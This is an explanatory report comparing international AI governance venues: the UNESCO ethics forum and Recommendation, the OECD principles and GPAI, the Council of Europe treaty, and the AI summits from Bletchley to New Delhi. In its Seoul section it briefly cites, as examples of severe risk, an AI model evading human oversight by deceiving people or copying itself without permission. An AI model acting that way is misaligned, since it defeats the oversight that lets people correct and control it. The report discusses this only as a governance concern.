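# The UNESCO Global Forum on the Ethics of AI and the other international venues for AI governance

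## What is the UNESCO forum, and what can it decide?

UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is an international conference where ministers, regulators, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how to govern AI. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has held it four times, each with a host government, in Prague in 2022, Kranj in Slovenia in 2024, Bangkok in 2025 and Riyadh in September 2026. The forum's purpose is to promote the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. According to DevelopmentAid's notice, *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, participants share their experience of AI policies and regulation so that every member state can put the Recommendation into practice.

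The forum cannot bind anyone. The *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) gives UNESCO three organs: a General Conference, an Executive Board of 58 states and a Secretariat. The General Conference meets every two years, and each member state has one vote in it. The forum is not one of the three organs, so it cannot adopt a recommendation or a treaty. Attendees can agree on a statement, sign a pledge or launch a project.

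### The Recommendation

The General Conference asked for the text in November 2019. In March 2020 UNESCO's Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions to draft it. According to UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021), they produced a first version in six weeks of work and revised it after a worldwide consultation that summer. Governments received the draft in September 2020 and negotiated the wording the following year. According to a UNESCO brochure in the GCED Clearinghouse, an online education library, the General Conference adopted the result by acclamation, meaning without a counted vote, on 23 November 2021. UNESCO then had 193 members, which did not include the United States.

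UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) begins with four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusiveness, and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. It then sets out ten principles, including privacy, human oversight and transparency, and eleven policy areas, ranging from data and gender to labour and health. The policy areas contain the more specific advice. Before releasing any system that might endanger human rights, developers should test it widely. States should not give AI systems legal personality, and should make sure that people can tell whether they are dealing with a machine. Developers from countries with ethical standards for AI should follow those standards when they export to countries that have none.

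One sentence in paragraph 26 drew particular attention: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." Social scoring means rating people on their conduct to reward or penalise them. The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* presented the sentence as a ban and quoted Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's lead spokeswoman for the text, who called such technologies invasive and named no country. "Ban" is too strong, because the sentence uses "should not", while the same paragraph earlier uses "must not" about the abuse of human rights. Neither phrase has legal force in this document.

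### What a recommendation obliges a state to do

The General Conference recommended that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures they need. A government that ignores all eleven policy areas breaks no UNESCO rule, but it still has two procedural duties under UNESCO's Constitution. Article IV requires each member to put a recommendation before its competent authorities within a year of the session that adopted it. Article VIII (1947 wording online at the National Library of New Zealand) requires each member to report periodically on the action it has taken.

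The reporting may not achieve much. Every member also has to report on three UNESCO recommendations about culture, which are also non-binding. An evaluation summarised by UNEG, the network of UN evaluation offices, found that the data in those reports were of mixed quality and that few people inside or outside UNESCO used them. Reports on AI could turn out better, but they depend on the same kind of process.

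A treaty, such as the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, goes further than a recommendation because it legally binds the states that ratify it. UNESCO calls its treaties conventions, and its General Conference needs a two-thirds majority to adopt one but only a simple majority to adopt a recommendation. A summit declaration, such as those from the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, usually creates fewer obligations than a recommendation. The governments present endorse it, but no constitution requires them to submit it to their national authorities or report on it. Lawyers call both recommendations and declarations soft law because states agree to them without being legally bound.

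UNESCO is one of several bodies working on AI governance. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy economies, has its own AI principles, and the UN opened a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Scholars of international relations call such a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, with no single body in charge, a regime complex. Among other things, these bodies compete over the claim to represent the Global South. The term is a loose name for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, and has no official list of members. UNESCO's Recommendation uses more formal UN categories, such as low- and middle-income countries and small island developing states. It says that these countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". To remedy this, paragraph 60 calls for funds to help them take part in international discussions and for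 easier travel to those discussions.

### The four forums

The theme in Prague was "Ensuring inclusion in the AI world". In a notice on the European Commission's *Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* page, the organisers promised a discussion of how the Recommendation could guide national digital policy. Such a discussion does not create a duty or a service. The notice mentioned nothing for governments to adopt and gave no attendance figure.

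Slovenia hosted the forum in February 2024 under the title "Changing the Landscape of AI Governance". The host government counted more than 600 participants from nearly 70 countries (GOV.SI, *The path to AI is our helpful and welcome assistant*). Eight technology companies, including Microsoft, Mastercard and Lenovo, signed an agreement there to build more ethical AI in line with the Recommendation (STA, *Major tech companies commit to UNESCO framework for ethical AI*, 2024). The agreement is a pledge, since companies are not members of UNESCO and the reporting duty in its Constitution applies only to states. It remains unclear whether any of the eight changed a product because of it.

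The other result from Kranj was the Global Observatory on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO presented there and was setting up with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. The observatory is an online library of country assessments, studies and examples of good practice. In a submission to a UN commission on science and technology, UNESCO (2025) mentioned the open publication of its country assessments.

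Thailand co-hosted the third forum from 24 to 27 June 2025. The forum's 22 thematic sessions and 11 side events covered gender, education, health and newer subjects such as neurotechnology. Published attendance figures differ widely. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation* reports over 1,200 participants from 88 countries, while *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026), from IRCAI, an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices, reports more than 2,700 from 90. The country counts nearly agree, so the two organisations probably differed in whom they counted as a participant. The higher figure might include online viewers or people at side events, but neither organisation describes its method. The lower figure is safer for comparison with other forums.

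UNESCO launched two networks in Bangkok, one for the national authorities that supervise AI and one for civil society and academia. Both are meant to share knowledge and build up institutions. A regulator that joins gains colleagues to consult but no new powers, because those come from national law. The follow-up on record is modest and comes from the forum's research workshop. In January 2026, IRCAI announced that UNESCO had published the workshop's proceedings, with 36 abstracts.

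The fourth forum ran from 14 to 17 September 2026 in Riyadh, on the theme of international cooperation for responsible AI. The Saudi Data and AI Authority organised it with UNESCO and ICAIRE, an international centre for AI research and ethics. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Riyadh Hosts UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* announced before the event that 194 countries would participate. That number appears to be UNESCO's total membership, which was 193 states in 2021, before the United States rejoined in 2023. Ajel News' *Global focus on UNESCO AI ethics forum set for Riyadh in 2026* (2026) described representatives of the 194 countries as "closely watching the outcomes", which doesn't require attending. Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026), published after the forum opened, reported 1,200 participants and more than 100 speakers.

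About 60 ministers and international representatives took part, according to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), which carries a Senegalese news agency's report. On 15 September, after a closed ministerial session, Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and ICAIRE announced a joint statement. The participants stressed that states should keep relying on the Recommendation. They called for more help from UNESCO with national AI strategies, and for particular attention to developing countries, notably in Africa, and to unequal access to AI infrastructure. allAfrica's account includes no deadline, sum of money or list of the governments that agreed. The statement is formally weaker than the Recommendation because the procedural duties in UNESCO's Constitution do not apply to it. Any work it creates is for UNESCO. Less than three months later,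 it is too early to look for results.

UNESCO's deputy head, Asa Regner, told the opening session that "AI is advancing at unprecedented speed, while governance struggles to keep pace" (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026). Abdullah Alghamdi, president of the Saudi authority, argued for common principles with policies that fit each country's priorities and culture, which a voluntary text already allows.

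### The readiness assessment

UNESCO's most practical tool for changing what governments do is the readiness assessment, a structured review of a country's laws, institutions and skills for governing AI. UNESCO promised in the Recommendation to develop one, and the forums have been used to compare results. Delegates at Kranj spent the first morning on the assessments, and UNESCO put assessments through peer review at Bangkok.

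Thailand is one of the countries taking part. Paragraph 49 of the Recommendation offers the review only to "interested Member States", so the government has to want it. The general method has assessors examine a country under five headings: law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. The science and education heading covers research spending, research output and AI talent. AI experts, data scientists and other groups explain their priorities and worries in a national consultation. UNESCO then works with the government on policy recommendations to address the gaps found, and offers help in carrying them out. The Thai government may accept or ignore this advice.

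The examples UNESCO gave suggest that the findings are concrete enough to be useful. Chile had no policy on AI and the environment because its ministries coordinated poorly over data. In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking areas failed in rural areas and in local languages. According to South Africa's assessment, 15% of the population had basic computer skills, against a world average of roughly 44%. In Kenya, the internet reached 17% of people in the countryside and 44% in towns. Much of this concerns development more than ethics. A ministry could have learned some of it from existing statistics, but the assessment puts it in one document under the government's name.

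Outside donors pay for much of the work. The Patrick McGovern Foundation has funded assessments in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Commission in 18, for a total of 57 if none overlap. The Slovenian government reported in February 2024 that around 50 countries were taking part and another 150 would join soon, which would add up to more countries than UNESCO has members. By November 2025, UNESCO put the number at "over 70". According to a UNESCO release reposted in Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, more than 80 countries are receiving help to write what appear to be the AI principles into national law. These counts all include countries at any stage of the process, so the number with a finished assessment must be lower.

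### The complaint that nobody enforces it

The main criticism of the Recommendation dates from its adoption. The news agency IPS pointed out in *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) that states would apply the text voluntarily, and that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for the kind of surveillance it opposes. Those governments could join in adopting the Recommendation by acclamation without changing their practices.

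Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's Director-General at the time, replied in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* that the text sets a global framework "while giving member states the responsibility to apply" it. This concedes the critics' point, but UNESCO had little choice, because its Constitution bars it from intervening in matters that are essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and governments regard policing as one of them. UNESCO therefore has to rely on persuasion, and there is some evidence that this works. More than 70 governments have volunteered for an assessment, and Alghamdi told the Riyadh forum that Saudi Arabia's 2022 AI ethics principles are in line with the Recommendation. But he was describing his own government, and a state can complete an assessment without giving up any of its surveillance systems. Persuasion works best on governments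 that were already willing to act but lacked the expertise.

### The United States and UNESCO

The United States has left UNESCO twice before, withdrawing in 1984 and returning about two decades later, then withdrawing again in 2017 and returning in 2023, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025). It therefore had no vote on the Recommendation in 2021, but a US official spoke on the panel about readiness in Kranj in 2024.

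On 22 July 2025 the Trump administration again gave notice that the United States would leave UNESCO. Under UNESCO's Constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the notice, so the United States remains a full member until the end of December 2026, as the State Department confirmed in Axios' *U.S. again withdraws from UNESCO, citing anti-Israel bias and "woke" causes* (2025). There is no sign of a reversal. 环球网's *美国将退出”！已正式通知欧洲委员会* (2026), a Chinese news report published on 30 September, still listed UNESCO among the bodies that Washington is leaving.

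The administration objected to "divisive social and cultural causes", to UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member and to its focus on the UN's development goals. It did not give AI as a reason. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) notes that the objection to Palestine's membership dates back to 2011 and has had support from both Democratic and Republican administrations. Azoulay rejected the charge of anti-Israel bias and cited UNESCO's work on Holocaust education.

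UNESCO can bear the loss of American funding, which had already fallen to 8% of its budget, but the loss for AI governance is harder to measure. From January 2027 the United States will have no vote in the General Conference and no duty to report to it on the Recommendation. American companies can still work with UNESCO. Azoulay said that it would keep working with private, academic and non-profit partners in the country, and the pledge that Microsoft and Mastercard signed at Kranj never depended on US membership.

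## How does the forum's work overlap with the OECD and the Council of Europe?

The OECD and the Council of Europe each have an AI text that overlaps with much of UNESCO's Recommendation. The OECD adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, two and a half years before UNESCO's text, and revised them in 2023 and 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention for signature in September 2024. All three texts call for respect for human rights, transparency, oversight and accountability. They differ mainly in who can join and in what they require of governments that do.

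| | OECD AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who negotiated it | OECD governments, with advice from over 50 experts | UNESCO's member states, from a draft by 24 experts | The Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states |
| Who may join | OECD members and any other government that adheres | All UNESCO members | The negotiators; other states by invitation, after entry into force |
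| Legal force | None | None | Binding on states that ratify, after entry into force |
| Private companies | Advice to them | Advice to them | Each state chooses how to deal with them |
| National security | No exemption | No exemption | States may leave it out; defence is outside the treaty |
| Checks on compliance | An OECD committee reports on implementation | States report to UNESCO; voluntary readiness assessments | States report to a conference of the parties; independent national oversight |

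The OECD and UNESCO texts are advice that governments were free to ignore, so governments had little reason to bargain for a security exemption. The lack of an exemption therefore does not make these texts stricter.

### What the OECD does that the forum does not

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI systems and five recommendations for governments. It is much shorter than UNESCO's text and has no separate policy areas on subjects such as gender or culture. In June 2019 the leaders of the G20, which includes China and India, welcomed principles drawn from it. By the 2024 revision the OECD text had 47 adherents, including the EU, according to Digital Watch's *OECD updates its AI Principles*.

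The OECD's most influential contribution may be its definition of an AI system. Since November 2023, the OECD has defined one as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The Council of Europe's negotiators adopted this wording almost unchanged. UNESCO chose not to give a single definition in its Recommendation, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. That is reasonable for a text on ethics, but regulators need a definition to know which products a rule covers.

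The OECD also collects information all year round. Its online observatory holds AI policies from almost 70 countries, and it tracks incidents in which AI systems reportedly caused harm. In February 2025, the OECD published a paper on a common framework for reporting such incidents, according to *AI Watch*, a guide to AI regulation by the law firm White & Case. The observatory that UNESCO presented at Kranj overlaps with the OECD's, since both publish material on national AI policies.

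The OECD also collects information directly from AI companies. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima process. Since 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary reporting scheme for the code. Participating companies answer a standard set of questions about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. The answers are the companies' own accounts, but outsiders can compare one company's answers with another's, which they can't do with a pledge signed at a conference.

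### GPAI and the merger of 2024

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) grew out of a 2018 proposal by Canada and France for an international panel on AI. The G7 rejected the idea in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, 2020). According to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026), fourteen countries and the EU founded GPAI on 15 June 2020 to support the responsible development and use of AI, in line with the human rights and democratic values in the OECD's text. Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* describes four working groups, supported by expert centres in Montreal and Paris, and a secretariat at the OECD.

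From 2020, the OECD housed GPAI's secretariat while running its own AI expert network. GPAI's executive council discussed a merger at three meetings between March and June 2024, according to a GPAI concept note (2024), and India announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi that July. The OECD (2024) explained that the two would combine their expertise and "expand their collective reach". It did not mention duplication in that explanation, but the two expert networks shared a host and a set of principles, so combining them was an obvious step.

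The partnership started with 44 countries: the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, bringing the total to 46. Senegal is the only African member. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* says that a government wishing to join must adhere to the OECD's text, play an active part in advancing AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate knowledgeable experts, and pay €20,000 a year. A poor country may have more trouble finding the experts than paying the fee, which is small for a state.

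At their February 2026 meeting, ministers from the member countries called for GPAI to expand "on the basis of shared values" (GPAI, 2026). Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy with a much-criticised human rights record, joined at the same meeting, which suggests that the ministers interpret the phrase broadly.

### How the Framework Convention binds a state

A government that signs the Council of Europe's AI treaty announces an intention, but it takes on legal duties only when it ratifies and the treaty is in force. It must then have laws or other measures that protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law wherever public authorities use AI. Existing laws can count, because the treaty text repeatedly uses the phrase "adopt or maintain" (Council of Europe, 2024). The negotiators wanted states to apply existing human rights to AI and did not intend to create new ones.

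Each state must give an independent national body the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but the treaty gives it no power to fine a government or overturn its decisions. A state can leave on little more than three months' notice.

The treaty is least strict about private companies. A state must address the risks they create, but it may choose between applying the treaty's main obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones. It must declare its choice and can change it later. Norway and the EU chose to apply the obligations, which the EU will do through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes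 the treaty's approach to public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated it.

States need not apply the Council of Europe's AI treaty to activities that protect their national security, though they must still respect international law. The treaty also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, and therefore much of the work inside AI laboratories, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

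The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so three members must still ratify, plus one more signatory, whether or not it is a member. If all four ratified in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027. No EU country has signed separately, but the three ratifications could come from the 15 other Council of Europe members that have signed.

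Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General of the Council of Europe, promoted the treaty at UNESCO's forum in Kranj seven months before it opened for signature. Pejčinović Burić (2024), in *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, described it as "Made in Europe, but open to the world". She named eleven non-member states that were helping to negotiate it. Five were Latin American (Uruguay, Peru, Mexico, Costa Rica and Argentina), and the other six were the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. None was African. By October 2026 Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay had signed.

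The Council of Europe's AI treaty is open to countries worldwide only under certain conditions. A state that took no part in the negotiations cannot sign it. That state has to wait until the treaty is in force and then receive an invitation, which any existing party can block. As a result, no African government can join at present, whereas almost every African government had a vote on UNESCO's Recommendation.

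### A biased welfare system under each text

Suppose a welfare agency uses an AI system to flag claims for suspected fraud. The system learned from old investigations, which concentrated on one ethnic minority, so it wrongly flags that group more often. A caseworker trusts the flag and stops a woman's benefit.

The OECD would call the agency an "AI actor" because it operates the system. Under the Principles, the agency should avoid discrimination, keep some human oversight and give the woman information that lets her challenge the result. It should explain the factors behind the result in plain terms only "where feasible and useful". If the agency refuses, the Principles give her no complaint procedure. Her government would then have departed from a text it promised to promote, and OECD reviewers may or may not notice.

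UNESCO's Recommendation has more provisions that apply to her situation. Under it, the government should have arranged an assessment of the system's impact on rights. The agency should tell her that an algorithm informed the decision, give her the reasons and let her put her case to an official who can correct it. The Recommendation also calls for an effective remedy against biased algorithmic decisions. These provisions are only advice, and she cannot appeal to UNESCO. Her lawyer could cite them as evidence of what governments accept as good practice, but her claim would have to rest on national law.

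The Framework Convention uses "shall" instead of "should", which makes its requirements binding. Because the agency is a public authority, the state cannot use the looser option for private companies, even if a contractor runs the system. The state also cannot easily claim the national security exemption, because the treaty covers ordinary criminal investigations unless security interests are at stake. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) lists welfare benefits among the uses that could lead to human rights violations, and it warns of officials who approve a computer's output without questioning it.

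The state would have to guard against discrimination and manage the system's risks, including by testing it before first use where appropriate. It would also have to ensure that the woman could get enough information to contest the decision and could complain to a competent national authority. The conference of the parties does not hear individual complaints. If she lives in a Council of Europe member state and loses in its courts, she may be able to go to the European Court of Human Rights. She would rely there on the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, as she already can.

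In practice, the treaty would therefore help her through its duty to disclose information, because a claimant who sees only her own refusal can rarely prove a pattern of bias. Until the treaty is in force, she has to find that evidence by other means. The Council of Europe's *How can we detect AI systems contributing to discrimination?* (2026) announces a new tool for detecting algorithmic discrimination and finding redress, and this tool doesn't depend on ratification.

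### Are the three organisations rivals?

They cooperate a good deal on substance. Officials from UNESCO and the OECD took part in the Council of Europe's negotiations, and the negotiators took both organisations' texts into account. The OECD has instructed its committee to consider the work of UNESCO and the Council of Europe. In 2021 all three joined five other international bodies in a shared website on AI policy, GlobalPolicy.AI. UNESCO also gave Pejčinović Burić, then head of the Council of Europe, a chance to seek support at Kranj for a stricter text than UNESCO's.

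Governments can also take part in both UNESCO's and the OECD's work. Alghamdi announced Saudi Arabia's entry into GPAI seven months before the September forum in Riyadh, which his Saudi authority organised. According to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia becomes first Arab nation to join global AI partnership* (2026), the country had also sent more than 60 policies to the OECD's observatory, the third-highest number of any country.

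The three organizations compete mostly over status. The OECD advertises its AI Principles as "the first intergovernmental standard on AI", UNESCO advertises the first global standard on AI ethics, and the Council of Europe (2026) advertises the "first-ever international legally binding treaty" of its kind. Each claim is defensible because each is qualified differently. Mathias Cormann, the OECD's Secretary-General, has gone further and called the Principles "a global reference point", although about four times as many governments adopted UNESCO's text as have adhered to the Principles.

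Competition for members and money is harder to demonstrate. The OECD wants more developing countries to join GPAI, but nearly all of them already belong to UNESCO and remain members when they join. The budgets do draw on some of the same sources, since Japan and the EU, for example, take part in GPAI and help to fund UNESCO's readiness assessments. This gives the organisations a reason to compete for grants, but it does not show that one has taken a grant from another. The overlap more certainly burdens small ministries, where the same few officials may have to answer every questionnaire and attend every meeting.

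### One central body or several?

One of the main arguments for a single institution is that scattered bodies duplicate each other's work and make participation expensive, especially for poorer states and civil society groups. Cihon and colleagues make this argument and add that a central body has more power to settle conflicts between rules. As an example of such a conflict, they cite the ozone treaty, which encouraged the use of chemicals called HFCs in place of ozone-depleting substances, although HFCs are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to resolve the contradiction. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules.

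Defenders of having several bodies can reply that separate institutions sometimes coordinate without a higher authority. The Council of Europe offers some support for this, since it used the OECD's definition of AI instead of writing a competing one. But sharing a definition is easier than reconciling incompatible instructions to a government, which texts this general rarely contain.

One argument against centralising AI governance is that it would be too slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, and AI changes much faster. There is also a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules, because strict rules deter states from joining. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement, for example, so that the United States could take part. And if a single institution fails, or falls under the influence of the companies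 it should oversee, there may be nothing to replace it.

Good design, such as expiry dates or regular renegotiation, can address part of this. On corporate influence, Cihon and colleagues note that having many separate bodies also favors powerful actors, because they can afford to send people to every meeting and smaller ones can't. A smaller body isn't necessarily faster either. The OECD went from deciding to form an expert group to adopting its Principles in a year, but the Framework Convention, also the work of a limited group, is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature. There is better support for the trade-off between breadth and depth. UNESCO got 193 states to adopt a text with no legal force, while the Framework Convention, the only binding text, has one ratification.

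Cihon and colleagues did not take either side. They expected AI governance to remain fragmented for the time being and advised researchers to monitor whether the institutions were organising themselves or falling short. Five years later, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reported that many researchers considered existing efforts insufficient because they relied on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The paper proposed a treaty under which an international network of safety institutes could halt the development of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Merging UNESCO's AI work with that of the OECD and the Council of Europe would not create such a network, since none of the three has the power to stop a company from training a model.

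## How does the forum differ from the AI summits begun at Bletchley?

Each AI summit is hosted by a different government, which decides whom to invite. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss severe harm from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland plans to host the next in Geneva in 2027. UNESCO's forum is backed by a permanent organisation and deals mainly with rights, bias, culture, education and the capacity of governments. The forum and the summits have grown more alike since 2023, mostly because the summits changed.

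### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain deliberately kept the first summit small. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, said the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). In the end about 150 people came. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as confirmed attendees 27 other governments and many of the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent. Half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). UNESCO was one of seven multilateral organisations on the government's list.

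Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They were most concerned about people misusing frontier AI and about humans losing control of it, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also mentioned bias, privacy and fairness, so the summits included UNESCO's subjects from the start, but they agreed to a programme of work on frontier AI.

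The Bletchley Declaration does not name UNESCO, but Britain's own account of the meeting, the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), credits UNESCO's Recommendation with "the broadest current international applicability".

At the summit, Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models and studies their risks. The countries present backed a scientific report on frontier AI under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Several governments and companies also agreed that states should test new models before release. But by April 2024, three of four developers had reportedly not given the access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

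Some participants wanted to go further, for instance by treating a model as dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, or by turning voluntary commitments into law. They left both ideas for later summits, and neither appears in the texts from Seoul or Paris.

### Seoul, May 2024

The most specific promises at Seoul came from the sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Samsung, that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a framework for measuring severe risks and state the threshold at which such a risk becomes intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that threshold, it would "not develop or deploy" the model.

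Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and no outside body can rule that it has crossed them. The commitments were still firmer than the pledge eight companies had signed at UNESCO's forum in Kranj three months earlier, because they set a deadline and required each company to publish a document. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, but other Chinese firms later made similar promises at home (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

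The governments signed two texts, both reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China attended but signed neither. The ministers planned to work out thresholds of their own for severe risk. Their examples of such risk were a model that could meaningfully help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

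The ten leaders and the EU also agreed to build a network of safety institutes, so that public testers in different countries could share methods and results. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has no power to stop a company from releasing a model. The network and the British institute have both since dropped "safety" from their names, and are now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and the AI Security Institute.

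Bengio's group published an interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* in time for the Seoul summit, a full version in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how well the known safeguards work, but leaves policy to governments. The UN's new Scientific Panel now covers some of the same topics.

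It is unclear whether UNESCO took part in the Seoul summit. The UK government's published list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes the OECD and the United Nations but not UNESCO. However, the list is incomplete, since it omits eight countries whose ministers signed the ministerial statement. That statement does not name UNESCO. The leaders' statement names the OECD, the Council of Europe and GPAI, but covers UNESCO only with the phrase "the UN and its bodies".

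### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, chaired it with India, and broadened both the participation and the agenda. Participants came from more than 100 countries. The Seoul summit had already placed "innovation" and "inclusivity" beside safety, and these subjects took up most of the final statement in Paris. The statement's priorities include access to AI for poorer countries, open markets, jobs and the environment (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

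In the statement's short passage on safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They added no new commitments and did not include the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul. They also did not mention Bengio's report, which had come out less than two weeks earlier.

The signatories acknowledged UNESCO's Recommendation and listed the Bangkok forum among the upcoming events where they would follow up on their commitments. The earlier Bletchley Declaration and Seoul texts had mentioned neither.

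The practical results were also closer to UNESCO's interests. Founding members launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union led a coalition on AI's environmental effects, with 91 partners, 37 of them technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). A working group on governance had met for seven months beforehand. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, counted 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups as members.

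Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action, an environmental organisation, reports 61 countries, perhaps because some joined late. The United States and Britain refused to sign, ThePrint reported.

The British government explained that it agreed with much of the statement but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little about national security. The nearest thing to an American explanation was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. That objection fits the statement poorly, since the statement created no regulation. The text gives more support to Britain's objection, although Britain's own summit had also left military AI aside. The Paris statement applied only to civil uses, "in line with the approach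 of previous Summits", according to a note reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

### New Delhi, February 2026

India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and built the declaration around seven pillars, which it called chakras, including training people, widening access to AI resources, economic growth, science and trusted systems. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes the result as a set of voluntary principles. The participants also supported a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI and a Global AI Impact Commons for sharing useful applications. Both are voluntary, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026 Champions Global Cooperation for Humanity's Benefit* (2026).

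Many reports, including Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), counted 88 endorsing countries. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave a more precise count of 86 countries and two international organisations (Deccan Chronicle, *India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, bringing the total to 91 (Free Press Journal, *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). UNESCO's part in the summit is harder to establish. The version of the declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) opens in the name of "participants from countries and international organizations", without naming the organisations.

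The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the New Delhi text. The United States and Britain had declined to sign the Paris statement, which was also voluntary, so the New Delhi text's voluntary character can't explain why they changed their minds. The text's emphasis on growth may have made it easier for the Trump administration to accept.

### Two kinds of harm

The forum's subject differs from that of the early summits, so governments have to respond differently. UNESCO's advice suits problems such as a biased welfare system, where officials can look for the problem in their own records and the people affected can complain or go to court.

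A model that could help someone build a biological weapon has to be tested for that capability before release, because a remedy afterwards may come too late. Testers need specialist knowledge and access to the unreleased model. Ministries in most countries have neither, and the decision to delay the release usually lies with a company abroad.

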